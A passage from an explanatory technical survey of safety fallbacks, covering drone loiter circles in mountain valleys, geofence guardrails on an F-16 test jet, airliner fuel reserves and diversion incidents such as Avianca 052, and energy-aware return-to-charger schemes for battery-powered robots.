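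The difficulty of planning on a map seems to depend more on how the valid areas connect than on the share of positions that are valid. That share is only 4 percentage points lower on the Gotthard map than on the Sargans map, yet planning took nearly ten times as long. The only way through the Gotthard map is a narrow pass.

### Crossing the Gotthard

The planned path over the Gotthard crosses ground where no valid circle exists, and Lim and colleagues note that the aircraft could not safely begin to loiter there. The path still meets their definition of safety, since from every point on it at least one endless trajectory stays within the band. Over this ground, the only such trajectory the planner has found is the rest of the path followed by the circle at the far end, so the aircraft's fallback is to continue with its existing plan.

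A planner with a short horizon would not have sent the aircraft into the pass. Suppose the stretch where the aircraft cannot safely circle is 600 metres long, which takes 40 seconds to cross at 15 metres per second. A six-second plan, like the one for the imaginary aircraft in the corridor, would cover only 90 metres and end inside that stretch, so the aircraft would turn away. Lim and colleagues can send their aircraft through because they have the whole map in advance and check the path to its end.

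During those 40 seconds, the aircraft is safe only if nothing unexpected happens. If a rescue helicopter comes up the pass, the aircraft may have no room to circle or turn back, and the proof covers only fixed terrain. Lim and colleagues leave replanning around priority air traffic to future work. A cable across the valley would be just as dangerous, and it would not appear on an elevation map of the ground.

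An overtaking car also goes through a stretch without a guaranteed fallback, which its planner is designed to keep short. The Alpine planner minimizes total path length, so it would choose a longer stretch out of reach of a circle if that shortened the whole path. It could instead penalize each second out of reach of a circle, and would then sometimes choose a detour.

The crossing is probably less risky than the map of valid positions suggests, partly because the test considers only level circles. An aircraft could also fly a tilted circle, climbing towards the mountain and descending away from it. With a climb and descent limit of 8.6 degrees, a tilted circle would fit on uniform slopes of up to about 40 degrees, compared with 32 degrees for a level one.

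The upper limit is also a legal one, so exceeding it causes no collision unless another aircraft is there. On an even 45-degree slope, a level circle would fit if the aircraft could go up to 144 metres from the ground instead of 120. Treating both limits as collisions keeps the planner simple but rules out this option. In an emergency, it seems better to break the height rule by 24 metres than to hit the mountain, provided the aircraft can climb that far in time.

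### Four legs above Riemenstalden

Lim and colleagues then flew a real aircraft in the Riemenstalden valley in Switzerland. It weighed 5.7 kilograms, had a wingspan of 2.3 metres and carried its own planning computer. The operator chose four destinations, one after another, from the valid positions, and the aircraft planned each route while circling and then flew it. On one leg it could not descend steeply enough to fly straight to its destination in the valley, so it took a long detour along the slope.

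The aircraft stayed within the band throughout. Its height differed from the plan by 0.65 metres on average and 6.69 metres at most. Its sideways error averaged 1.06 metres, with a maximum of 14.6 metres. The largest errors came during a climbing right turn after a long descent, and Lim and colleagues attribute them to sudden changes of curvature where path segments join.

These results are good, but they were partly due to luck. At one point the planned path came within 0.56 metres of the upper limit, which is less than the average height error. The largest errors happened where the aircraft had plenty of room. The planner did not allow for tracking errors or wind, so the proof did not rule out a 6-metre error at the tightest spot.

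Lim and colleagues suggest narrower height limits or a larger turning radius where the autopilot is less accurate or the terrain is steeper. The formula for an even slope shows the drawbacks of these changes.

| Case | Turning radius | Height band | Steepest slope for a level circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tests | 66.67 m | 50–120 m | 32° |
| Flight test | 80 m | 50–120 m | 26° |
| Flight test with a 7 m margin at each limit | 80 m | 57–113 m | 20° |
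| Planning tests with room for a 5 m/s wind | 119 m | 50–120 m | 17° |

A modest breeze takes away more of the mountain than the tracking errors do.

The aircraft could also hover, a fallback that the proof did not use. It was a tiltrotor, which can turn its front propellers upwards, and it took off and landed that way. A safety pilot stood by as well.

### Loops that close in spite of the wind

In wind, an aircraft never returns to exactly the state in which it began the lap. In *Online Safety Verification of Trajectories for Unmanned Flight* (2015), Althoff, Althoff and Scherer therefore replace the single circular path with a tube around it. They compute every state the aircraft could be in, given limits on wind and sensor errors, and follow this set around the circle. If the set after another lap lies entirely inside the states already covered, further laps add no new states. The tube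 is then an invariant set, and the aircraft can stay in it forever as long as the wind and sensor errors keep within the limits.

The set does not always close at the first attempt, so the program follows it until successive laps look nearly the same. It then encloses the set in a slightly larger box and checks whether the next lap ends inside that box. If it doesn't, the program enlarges the box and tries again.

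The example is a helicopter that enters the circle from a speed of 50 metres per second, at which it flies much like an aeroplane. A circle at the maximum bank of 30 degrees failed the check because correcting errors would have required a steeper bank. A circle at 25 degrees, with a radius of 176.1 metres, passed. The verified circle therefore leaves some bank in reserve for corrections, whereas the Alpine planner leaves none.

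The reserve in this example is small, however. The calculation allows for a wind of up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. The breeze in the table above is ten times as strong. Allowing for stronger wind would require a wider tube or a larger circle. Althoff and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

The calculation also takes three to five times as long as the manoeuvre itself, which can last 70 seconds at high speed. The helicopter would therefore carry precomputed tubes and shift and rotate them to wherever it needs one. In flight, its computer has to verify only the next two to four seconds of the intended path and check that they end inside the entrance of a stored tube. This takes about 80 per cent of the time the helicopter needs to fly that stretch, which is just fast enough.

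A stored circle can't serve as a fallback where it doesn't fit in the free space. *Robust and Recursively Feasible Real-Time Trajectory Planning in Unknown Environments* (2021) describes a planner that instead builds a loop while the vehicle is moving. The loop is made of funnels, each a region around a short stretch of path within which the vehicle stays despite limited disturbances. If each funnel ends inside the entrance of the next, the vehicle can follow the whole chain. If the last funnel also leads back into an earlier one, the vehicle can keep going round the loop without braking.

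The method is meant for vehicles such as fixed-wing aircraft, but the experiment used a robotic car that followed its path at a fixed speed. The planner ran more than 16 times a second and kept the car out of dead ends. Such a loop could be long and thin, which would help in a narrow valley, but the vehicle would still need room to turn at both ends. An aircraft would also have to account for altitude and wind.

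### Turning because stopping takes too long

Circling can be the better fallback even for an aircraft that can hover. The Boeing Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, would travel nearly 2.1 kilometres before stopping from 56 metres per second at a deceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. Its laser scanner has a range of 800 metres, according to Althoff and colleagues. At a bank of 25 degrees, the helicopter can turn with a radius of less than 700 metres without slowing down.

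In *Emergency Maneuver Library*, Arora, Choudhury and colleagues used this to let the helicopter fly faster than its stopping distance would allow. They generated 500 escape manoeuvres that combine braking and turning, and selected a small set in advance. The program first picks the manoeuvre most likely to be free of obstacles, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the chance that at least one in the set is free. Manoeuvres that go to different places are more useful than several good ones side by side, which a single obstacle could block. In an example at 25 metres per second, adding more than about five manoeuvres brought little further benefit.

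In flight, the computer applies the usual switching rule, except that any manoeuvre in the set can serve as the fallback if it stays in space the scanner has found to be clear. Arora and colleagues report four months of flight tests at up to 56 metres per second, in which the helicopter avoided trees and mountains and landed by itself. The manoeuvres in these tests ended in a hover, but they could end in a loiter circle instead.

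The scanner can detect a thin power line only from close by, so space that it reports as clear may still contain one. In *Connected Invariant Sets for High-Speed Motion Planning in Partially-Known Environments*, Althoff and Scherer therefore keep many circles available at once. In their simulation, a helicopter can choose among 15 circles, three on each of five levels, all at least 8 metres apart. They calculate that one power line can block at most four circles. Three lines can therefore block at most twelve, leaving at least three open wherever the lines are.

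The helicopter chooses an escape circle only once it is close enough to see the lines. Because the circles may extend beyond the space it can fully see at the start, it can fly 11 to 18 per cent faster than with a single escape circle. The guarantee requires a limit on the number of hidden lines, and a fourth line in the wrong place could invalidate it.

### An F-16 against an invisible wall

The largest test of a turning fallback used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The system, called Guardrails, had to keep the jet on one side of a geofence (an imaginary boundary), between a minimum and maximum altitude, and within g-force limits while a human pilot tried to break these limits.

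The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails continually simulates this turn from the present state and computes a safety margin $h$, which is zero when the turn would only just succeed. Most monitors described so far switch completely from the main controller to the fallback. Guardrails mixes the two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{turn}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)} .$$

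Here $\lambda$ is the fallback's share of the control, and $\beta$ sets how early the fallback begins to act. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot notices nothing. At the edge of the safe region, $\lambda$ is one and the fallback has full control. If the pilot commands a roll towards the fence at 40 degrees per second and the fallback commands 20 degrees per second the other way, the two cancel when $\lambda$ reaches two thirds.

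Guardrails completed all fourteen test points. In one, the pilot flew straight at the fence, and the system banked the jet until it was flying alongside it. The pilot then tried and failed for about 25 seconds to roll into the fence. In another, the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to breach the fence, the floor and the g-limits. The jet never crossed the fence or left the permitted heights.

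The jet exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails restricted the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g but relied on a simple model of the aircraft's response, and the real response overshot. Singletary and colleagues could remove the overshoots with a margin or a better model. The excess was harmless here, but it shows that a proof about a simplified aircraft does not carry over exactly to the real one. The model also omits wind and treats airspeed as constant, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. A slower aircraft turns more tightly at the same bank, which helps it avoid crossing a fence, but its wings can produce less lift to hold its height in the turn.

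The tests are strong evidence that the system can resist a hostile pilot, but weaker evidence about how it would fly near real obstacles. The floor was at 18,700 feet and the fence was a line on a map, so a small error would have done no harm. Guardrails also began to act some way above the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against it. A valley with 70 metres between floor and ceiling would leave no room for that margin or the bobbing.

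The turn also does not form a closed path. An aircraft that approaches a single straight fence and turns 180 degrees can keep flying away from it. If a second fence or a valley wall is behind the aircraft on its approach, the aircraft will need another manoeuvre after the turn.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, use a full circle as the fallback for a simulated aircraft of the same kind. For an aircraft that flies at speed $V$ with bank angle $\phi$, the radius is

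$$\rho=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi} .$$

In a steady level turn without wind, the aircraft stays on this circle, so it can never reach the fence if the circle's centre is more than $\rho$ from the fence. Checking this distance proves safety for all time without simulating a lap.

When the simulation mixed the commands with the exponential formula, the aircraft rolled back and forth along the fence as control passed between the two controllers. The rolling disappeared with the method of van Wijk and colleagues, which gives the fallback the smallest share of the command that still guarantees safety.

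The aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and banks at 45 degrees, which gives it a turning radius of 4.1 kilometres. At that speed and bank, it would be unable to fall back on circling between two parallel fences less than about 8.2 kilometres apart.

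## Airliners in holding patterns: fallbacks that use up fuel

An airliner that cannot land yet also flies in circuits. Air traffic controllers send it to a holding pattern, usually an oval at a fixed height, where it waits for a free runway or better weather.

Suppose a Boeing 737 in a holding pattern burns 37 kilograms of fuel a minute and takes four minutes to fly a lap. After each lap it has the same position, speed and heading as before, but 148 kilograms less fuel. Like the hover of a battery-powered quadrotor, the holding pattern is therefore not an invariant set, and neither is any other set of airborne states, because fuel eventually runs out. The aircraft can stay indefinitely only on the ground, so the fallback is the flight to a runway.

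### How long a crew can wait

Let $q$ be the fuel on board and $q_{\text{res}}$ the reserve that the crew wants to have left after landing. Let $C_i(x,t)$ be the fuel that the aircraft needs to fly the cheapest safe route from its present state $x$, at time $t$, to runway $i$ and land there. The crew's margin is

$$M=q-q_{\text{res}}-\min_i C_i(x,t),$$

where the minimum covers only runways that will be usable when the aircraft arrives. As long as $M$ is not negative, the crew has a fallback that keeps the reserve intact.

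Each lap of the hold reduces $q$ and returns the aircraft to the same distance from the runway, so $M$ falls by one lap's fuel. On the route to the runway that burns the least fuel, each kilogram burned also reduces the fuel still needed by a kilogram, so $M$ stays the same. A crew that leaves the hold while $M$ is positive or zero can therefore land with its reserve, provided the estimate of $C_i$ was right. This is the same induction behind the fallback guarantee, with the parked aircraft as the invariant set.

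The check now has to cover the whole flight to the runway instead of one lap. It never has to extend beyond the time when the fuel runs out, so its horizon is finite, unlike the one needed for the robot on a line. But the model of the future has to include the wind along the route, the weather on arrival and whether the airport will be open.

For example, a crew might be holding with 90 minutes of fuel. The destination is closed, the nearest usable runway is at an alternate airport 35 minutes away, and the crew wants a 30-minute reserve. The crew can hold for 90 − 35 − 30 = 25 minutes before diverting.

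| Time in the hold | Fuel left | Fuel left after landing at the alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 90 min | 55 min |
| 25 min | 65 min | 30 min |
| 40 min | 50 min | 15 min |
| 55 min | 35 min | 0 min |
| 60 min | 30 min | cannot reach it |

After 55 minutes, the aircraft can no longer reach a runway at that distance. If the destination stays closed, the aircraft will come down somewhere other than a runway, even though its engines will run normally for another half hour.

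Wind can change these figures. At 400 knots, the 35-minute flight to the alternate covers 233 nautical miles. An 80-knot headwind lengthens the flight to almost 44 minutes and cuts the permitted holding time from 25 minutes to 16.

The crew can also hold for longer by giving up the alternate. If the destination is 10 minutes from the hold and the crew is certain that it will reopen, they can hold for 90 − 10 − 30 = 50 minutes. But if the destination is still closed after 50 minutes, they can reach the alternate with only five minutes of fuel to spare.

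### Avianca Flight 052

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 flying from Medellín, Colombia, to Kennedy airport in New York ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). Controllers had put the aircraft in holding patterns three times, for 77 minutes in all, because of poor weather in the north-eastern United States.

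| Hold | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Over Norfolk, Virginia | 19:04–19:23 | 19 min |
| Near Atlantic City, New Jersey | 19:43–20:12 | 29 min |
| 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy | 20:18–20:47 | 29 min |

Controllers had told the crew to expect clearance at 20:30, and then at 20:39. At 20:44 they changed the time to 21:05. The first officer, who made all the radio calls, replied that he thought the flight needed priority. When a controller asked how long the aircraft could hold, he said about five minutes. He said the alternate was Boston, but "we run out of fuel now".

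The aircraft left the hold at 20:47. Controllers fitted it into the normal sequence of arrivals and once had it fly a full circle to create space. At 21:23, on its approach, it met windshear, a sudden change in the wind along its path. It was 200 feet up and 1.3 miles from the runway when the captain asked where the runway was. None of the three pilots could see it, and they broke off the landing.

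A controller then proposed to take the aircraft about 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked whether that was fine for its fuel. "I guess so," the first officer said. The first engine failed nine minutes after the missed approach, and by 21:34 the aircraft had crashed about 16 miles from the airport. Height also stores energy, since an airliner without power can glide perhaps 15 to 20 times its height. From 3,000 feet, where this aircraft had been flying, it could glide at most 10 nautical miles.

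The alternate, Boston, was out of reach before anyone mentioned it on the radio. The engines began to fail about 46 minutes after the aircraft left the third hold, and Boston was about 190 nautical miles from that hold, probably 40 minutes or more including the approach. The first officer was about right that Boston was no longer an option. To land there with 30 minutes of fuel left, the crew would have had to divert around the start of the third hold, roughly half an hour before they left it. The estimate is rough because a jet burns fuel faster at low altitude than it would have on the way to Boston, but an error of ten minutes would still put the decision in the first half of that hold.

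### What a clearer call could have changed

The crew never told controllers that it had an emergency. After the missed approach, the captain twice told the first officer to do so. The first officer acknowledged a heading and, in the same sentence, told the tower that they were running out of fuel. He then assured the captain that he had passed the message on.

Even the earlier reply about five minutes reached the controllers at Kennedy with most of its meaning lost. The controller who relayed it asked whether they could take the flight "or I'll set him up for his alternate". He later told investigators that he had not heard all of the first officer's transmission. He thought the aircraft could hold for five more minutes and then go to Boston, when in fact it could go only to Kennedy.

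By 20:46 the aircraft could no longer reach Boston, whatever the crew told controllers, but an emergency call could have got it to Kennedy sooner. The hold was only 39 nautical miles from the airport, yet the aircraft took 36 minutes to get from there to the missed approach. If controllers had brought it in 15 minutes earlier, the crew would have had about 24 minutes of fuel left after the missed approach instead of nine, which would probably have been enough for a second attempt to land.

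Once the flight lost its alternate, it depended on one airport, and the crew's failure to communicate then used up most of the time it had left. The NTSB included both problems in its probable cause, citing the crew's failure to manage the fuel load and its failure to report the emergency. It listed the Federal Aviation Administration's poor management of traffic flow and the lack of standard terms for low fuel as contributing factors. In a case study of the crash, the pilot James Albright acknowledges that it would never have happened if the first approach had succeeded. But without an alternate, the flight's safety depended on that approach and, if it failed, a second attempt within nine minutes.

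### The condition as a rule

Today's rules require a flight to meet this condition both when the airline plans it and while the aircraft is in the air. FlyMag's *One Shot To Land* describes the layers of fuel that European rules require before departure. Trip fuel takes the aircraft to its destination, and contingency fuel, typically 5 per cent of the trip fuel, covers errors in the forecast. Alternate fuel is for the flight from the destination to another airport. The last layer is the final reserve, which for a jet is enough to hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet above the airport. The captain may add more fuel.

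The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for civil aviation, require the captain to ensure throughout the flight that the aircraft can reach an airport and land safely with its final reserve intact. This is the condition $M\ge 0$, with the final reserve as $q_{\text{res}}$. Once a crew commits to landing at one airport, it may use its alternate fuel for holding, as in the 50-minute example. This gives it more time to wait but removes the option of diverting to the alternate.

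Two standard declarations now replace the improvised phrases of 1990. A crew declares "minimum fuel" when it has committed to one airport and any further delay may mean landing with less than the final reserve. This warns controllers but does not give the aircraft priority. The crew must declare an emergency with "Mayday fuel" as soon as it calculates that it will land with less than the final reserve at the nearest safe airport. Flight 052 had reached that point by 20:46 at the latest, since even a direct 20-minute approach to Kennedy would have left only about 26 minutes of fuel.

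The system worked for a Qantas 737 flying to Perth in July 2022, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes in *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO, abeam Wave Rock, Western Australia* (2023). Controllers announced a delay well beyond the published estimate, and the aircraft did not have enough fuel to wait that long. The crew declared a fuel Mayday, received priority and landed without using the final reserve fuel.

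### When the nearest runway is hours away

Over an ocean, even the route to a runway that uses the least fuel may take hours, and a twin-engine aircraft may have to fly it on one engine. Unless the airline has special approval, a large twin-engine airliner must stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at its single-engine speed. Approval often extends this limit to 180 minutes, and for some aircraft types to more than five hours. Pilots call these rules ETOPS, short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

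An airliner must carry enough fuel for an emergency at the worst point of its route. Planners usually assume that the cabin loses pressure there, which forces the aircraft down to about 10,000 feet, where it burns much more fuel per mile. It must still have enough to reach a diversion airport, hold for 15 minutes and land.

For two diversion airports 2,000 nautical miles apart and a speed of 400 knots, the worst point in still air is halfway between them, 150 minutes from each. A 50-knot wind along the route moves that point 125 miles towards the upwind airport, but either airport is still 150 minutes away. Losing an airport has a larger effect. If one closes when the aircraft is 500 miles from it, the other is 1,500 miles away, or 225 minutes, well beyond a 180-minute limit. Airlines therefore have to check before departure that the forecast for each diversion airport is good enough for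 the whole period when the aircraft might need it.

Some destinations have no other airport within practical reach. St Helena, in the South Atlantic, is about 700 nautical miles from the nearest runway, on Ascension Island. When the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (2026) investigated a flight to St Helena, it found that the question of letting such flights nominate Ascension's airfield as a diversion was still unresolved. For isolated airports, the rules generally allow a jet to carry two hours of fuel to use over the destination instead of fuel to reach an alternate. This gives bad weather time to pass, but once the aircraft is too far along to turn back, it has to land on the island.

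### Storm Amy, October 2025

On 3 October 2025, a Boeing 737 on a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick landed at Manchester with 363 kilograms of fuel, below its final reserve of about 1,100 kilograms. None of the 171 passengers and six crew was hurt. Haynes (2026) describes the AAIB's report on the flight in *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds*.

The crew expected Storm Amy to cause trouble and took on 1,322 kilograms of extra fuel, according to the German-language article *Wie einer Boeing 737-800 fast der Treibstoff ausging* (2026). They also chose Manchester as their preferred alternate instead of nearby Glasgow because Manchester had better weather.

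At Prestwick, a windshear warning sounded at about 264 feet, and the crew broke off the landing and climbed away (a go-around). They then held until another aircraft of the same type had landed, and tried again. This time the warning came at about 50 feet. The crew had already told controllers that another failed approach would mean diverting straight to Manchester, but Manchester refused the diversion.

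The AAIB found that Manchester should have accepted the flight. Under the airport's procedures, its airfield control unit was responsible for deciding, based on whether there was room on the ground. Airfield control instead told air traffic control that the handling agent, the company that services aircraft on the ground, could not take the flight. Investigators could not establish how this happened. Manchester had already accepted 19 diversions that day.

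Glasgow was reporting windshear too, so the crew went to Edinburgh. There a third warning sounded at 745 feet, and the aircraft went around with 2,164 kilograms of fuel. The crew estimated that they could reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kilograms left, but the flight computer predicted 300. The commander declared a fuel Mayday and headed for Manchester.

The computer predicted that the flight to Manchester would use 1,864 kilograms. To arrive with the final reserve, the aircraft would have needed 2,964 kilograms, 800 more than it had. A few minutes earlier it had satisfied the rule comfortably, because Edinburgh's runway was just ahead and the tanks held about 1,000 kilograms more than the reserve. The margin dropped at once when the landing at Edinburgh, which the calculation had assumed, became doubtful, whereas in the holding example it shrank a little with every lap.

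The crew could have tried Edinburgh again, and Haynes notes that a successful landing there might have kept the final reserve intact. But the flight to Manchester left only 300 kilograms of fuel to spare, and the engines had burned about 120 kilograms a minute at go-around power. A fourth windshear encounter could have used up that margin in two and a half minutes, so another failed approach at Edinburgh would probably have put Manchester out of reach. The commander judged Manchester the safest option. The aircraft would almost certainly land there with less than the final reserve, but it had a much better chance of landing at the first attempt. This seems a reasonable use of the reserve, although the crew was already in a poor position.

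The AAIB also noted that the crew had not considered a closer airport, such as Newcastle, once the aircraft was flying south. Manchester had been the preferred alternate from the start, which may have influenced the decision. The condition depends on whichever route to a usable runway needs the least fuel, but a crew under pressure may check only the runway it already has in mind. Diverting to Newcastle would have saved fuel, but it was closer to the storm and landing there might have been no easier.

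Press reports differ on how much fuel the aircraft had left. Early ones, such as AVweb's *Ryanair Flight Lands With Six Minutes of Fuel Remaining*, put it at 220 kilograms. The AAIB reported 363 kilograms at touchdown and 240 shortly before the engines stopped at the gate. Sky TG24's *Aereo Ryanair atterra a Manchester con 9 minuti di carburante residuo* (2026) converts the 363 kilograms into nine minutes of flight, while Haynes puts it at little more than three minutes at go-around power. The shorter time matters more for a crew that may have to abandon a landing. The AAIB thought it unlikely that the aircraft had enough fuel for another go-around at Manchester, so a vehicle on the runway could have caused a crash.

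### Alternates that fill up together

A similar sequence had occurred less than two years earlier, on 21 December 2023, when a Boeing 787 that had crossed the Atlantic was holding for Manchester in high winds. According to the AAIB, the commander decided to divert to the nominated alternate, East Midlands, which refused the diversion for lack of capacity. The aircraft went to Birmingham instead, met windshear and had to go around. The crew declared a fuel emergency and landed on the second approach with less than the final reserve of fuel.

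That crew had also taken 984 kilograms of extra fuel, and it did declare the emergency. The Independent reports that controllers at Birmingham still cleared another aircraft to land first, which added 25 nautical miles to the flight, or about seven minutes at 210 knots. A correct declaration gives a crew priority only if the controllers can act on it, and Birmingham's own investigation found that they were dealing with several aircraft at the time.

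In both cases, the weather that closed the destination also filled the alternates, much as a single power cut stopped many robotaxis at once. A fuel plan that relies on the alternate's good forecast doesn't account for the other aircraft that will divert there. Crews can guard against this by leaving the hold early enough to reach another airport if the alternate can't take them. In the example with 90 minutes of fuel, suppose the next airport is 15 minutes beyond the alternate. If the crew might not learn until arrival that the alternate can't take them, they have to leave the hold after 10 minutes instead of 25. If they can get a firm answer before leaving, they may be able to fly straight to the other airport and lose less holding time.

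Aircraft still land with less than their final reserve fuel. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered G-WUNC operated by Wizz Air UK*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, lists one such landing near Casablanca in January 2026. East Midlands and Birmingham airports took safety action after the 787 incident, and East Midlands clarified which of its offices should answer diversion requests. Manchester did not remind its staff and partners who decides on them until after the Ryanair flight.

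## Battery-powered robots that must reach a charger

A battery-powered robot has to compare its remaining charge with the charge it needs to reach its charger, much as an airline crew compares the fuel on board with the fuel needed to reach a runway. The robot often has to do this many times a day and without a crew. Many commercial robots use a simpler rule and turn back when the battery falls to a fixed percentage.

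### Wasteful nearby, unsafe far away

*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) tested the simple rule on a simulated rover exploring mazes 30 metres square. The rover could use up to 12,000 joules per trip. Under the paper's power model, it draws about 44 watts when driving straight at half a metre per second, or about 88 joules per metre.

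Suppose the rover turns back when 30 per cent of its energy budget, or 3,600 joules, is left. The table shows what happens at two distances from the charger, and if the operator raises the threshold to 44 per cent.

| Path back to the charger | Energy needed | Threshold of 30% | Threshold of 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 440 J | arrives with 3,160 J unused | arrives with 4,840 J unused |
| 60 m | 5,270 J | stops after 41 m | arrives with almost nothing left |

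The higher threshold is just enough at 60 metres, but at 5 metres it wastes 40 per cent of the budget. The right threshold also depends on speed. At a tenth of a metre per second, the rover's electronics run five times as long for each metre, so the rover uses about 247 joules per metre and would travel less than 15 metres on the 3,600 joules.

In the simulations, thresholds of 50 and 60 per cent were safe at the higher speed, but the rover came back with a lot of unused energy. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it often exceeded its budget. At the lower speed, it exceeded the budget in most runs with a fixed threshold.

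### Two seconds of mission, then the way home

A better rule compares the remaining energy with the cost of the actual trip home. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Eclares*, do this with a filter called eware, short for "energy-aware", which they built on the gatekeeper method. It sits between the program that plans a quadrotor's mission and the controller that flies it. Every two seconds, it goes through these steps:

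1. Take the next two seconds of the planned mission.
2. Plan a flight to the charger from the point where those two seconds end.
3. Simulate both parts, using a model of the quadrotor and its battery.
4. If the quadrotor reaches the charger before the battery is empty, commit to this new trajectory. Otherwise, keep the trajectory from the last successful check.

For example, suppose a full battery drains steadily over 150 seconds and the flight home takes 16 seconds. Two more seconds of mission followed by the flight home would use 12 per cent of the battery. With 13 per cent left, the quadrotor passes the check and continues its mission. Two seconds later it has about 11.7 per cent. If another two seconds of mission and the flight home would again use 12 per cent, the check fails. The quadrotor then flies home on the trajectory it has already committed to and reaches the charger with 1 per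 cent left.

The proof is the usual induction for fallbacks. The quadrotor starts with a committed trajectory that ends at the charger, and replaces it only with another that does the same. If no replacement passes, the quadrotor still has enough energy to finish the old trajectory, because the simulation covered its full length. The invariant set consists of the docked states, since the quadrotor can stay on the charger without draining its battery.

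*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) defines the resting place more loosely, as all states within a certain radius of the charging station. The guarantee therefore also depends on the quadrotor landing and the charger working.

In simulation, the quadrotor surveyed an area of 20 by 20 metres and returned with 3 per cent of its charge left, give or take 1 per cent. Without the filter, it continued its mission until it crashed. The comparison shows a single flight, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate. Naveed and colleagues had set the minimum charge to zero. The remaining 3 per cent was a side effect of checking only every two seconds, not a reserve for errors in the model, and they note that more frequent checks would reduce it.

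### A way back through unknown terrain

A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may underestimate the distance back to its charger. If it assumes it can cross an unexplored room and finds a wall there, a 20-metre return may become a 60-metre one. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, avoid this by planning the return only through space already known to be safe.

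The ReRoot algorithm grows trees of paths backwards from every known place where the robot can renew its resource. The trees spread through the known safe space, and each point on a tree stores the path back to such a place that uses the least of the resource, among those found so far. As the robot explores, the trees grow and it may find paths back that use less.

The gatekeeper part then commits to the longest segment of the mission that leaves the robot enough energy to return to the charger, whereas eware tries only one segment length. The proof, like the original gatekeeper proof, assumes that space once known to be safe stays safe. In an office building, someone could break this assumption by closing a door behind the robot.

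The limited resource in the simulation was position accuracy rather than energy. A fixed-wing drone flew at 10 metres per second without satellite navigation and estimated its position from camera images. The error grew by 3 centimetres for every metre flown and returned to zero when the drone reached a visual landmark. With a permitted error of 9 metres, the drone could fly up to 300 metres between landmarks. It also had to keep at least eight recognisable features in view.

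The direct route to the goal crossed part of a field with too few features, so the drone turned back. It mapped more of the field as it turned, and went back to the start when its error budget required it. On later attempts it reached a landmark in the middle of the field and then the goal, without violating either limit.

With a permitted error of 5 metres, the drone could fly only 167 metres between landmarks. It could not reach the middle landmark or the goal and return safely, so it kept flying out and coming back. The guarantee still held, but the mission could never succeed, and the operator would have to notice this and stop it.

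The same mathematics applies to a battery if energy used replaces position error. However, a real drone must limit both, and circling a landmark to reduce position error, as the drone did in the simulation, would drain its battery. Cherenson and colleagues leave combining several such limits to future work.

### One charger for several robots

Two quadrotors may each have enough energy to reach the charger, but if they arrive together, one has to wait in the air because the other's fallback blocks its own. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks the gaps between arrivals before running eware for each robot.

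Their program sorts the robots by remaining flight time, with the robot that has least as number 0. For robot number $k$, the remaining flight time $T_F^k$ has to satisfy

$$T_F^k > T_R+T_E+k\,T_\delta .$$

$T_R$ is the time a robot needs to return, and $T_E$ is the time between checks. $T_\delta$ is how long each robot occupies the charger, including a buffer for it to leave. If any robot fails the test, robot 0 returns to the charger immediately, even if it could have flown for longer.

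In the simulations, a return took 18 seconds, the program checked once a second and $T_\delta$ was 15 seconds. If four identical quadrotors take off together, the last in the list needs more than 18 + 1 + (3 × 15) = 64 seconds of flight time. When all four are down to 64 seconds of flight time, the program sends one home. The others follow when they have 49, 34 and 19 seconds left. From then on they are 15 seconds apart, and each can use nearly all of its battery before it returns.

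The formula also implies a maximum team size. With batteries that last 150 seconds, at most nine quadrotors could take off together. Forty quadrotors would need batteries that last just over ten minutes.

Naveed and colleagues compared the full method with each of its two checks alone, using four simulated quadrotors.

| Method | Visits to the charger | Simultaneous arrivals | Violations of the energy minimum |
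|---|---|---|---|
| eware alone | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gap check alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both checks | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The charger may also be a rover that moves during the mission. The program then predicts where the rover will be 18 seconds later and calculates a region that should contain it with 95 per cent probability. Each quadrotor must arrive at the meeting point with enough energy to reach the furthest edge of this region. In a simulation, 40 quadrotors returned with about 8 per cent of their charge left when the charger moved and 3 per cent when it stood still. This reserve makes a successful landing likely but not certain, because the rover may be outside the region.

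The method also worked indoors on real hardware, with three quadrotors sharing a fixed charger and two sharing a rover. Planning and sending messages took about 0.6 of the 1.5 seconds between checks. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) applies the same pair of checks to three robots and a mobile charger.

*meSch* assumed instant recharging in all its experiments, which is closer to swapping a battery than to plugging in. If charging took 30 minutes, a second quadrotor would need more than 30 minutes of flight time left when the first returned to the charger, and many small quadrotors cannot fly that long on a full battery. The schedule also depends on a central computer. If that computer fails, two robots may arrive at the charger together. Losing a quadrotor does not cause this problem, because the program then has one fewer condition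 to check.

### An energy barrier

Fouad and colleagues enforce the energy condition without simulating a complete return at every check. They use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The controller may choose only commands for which

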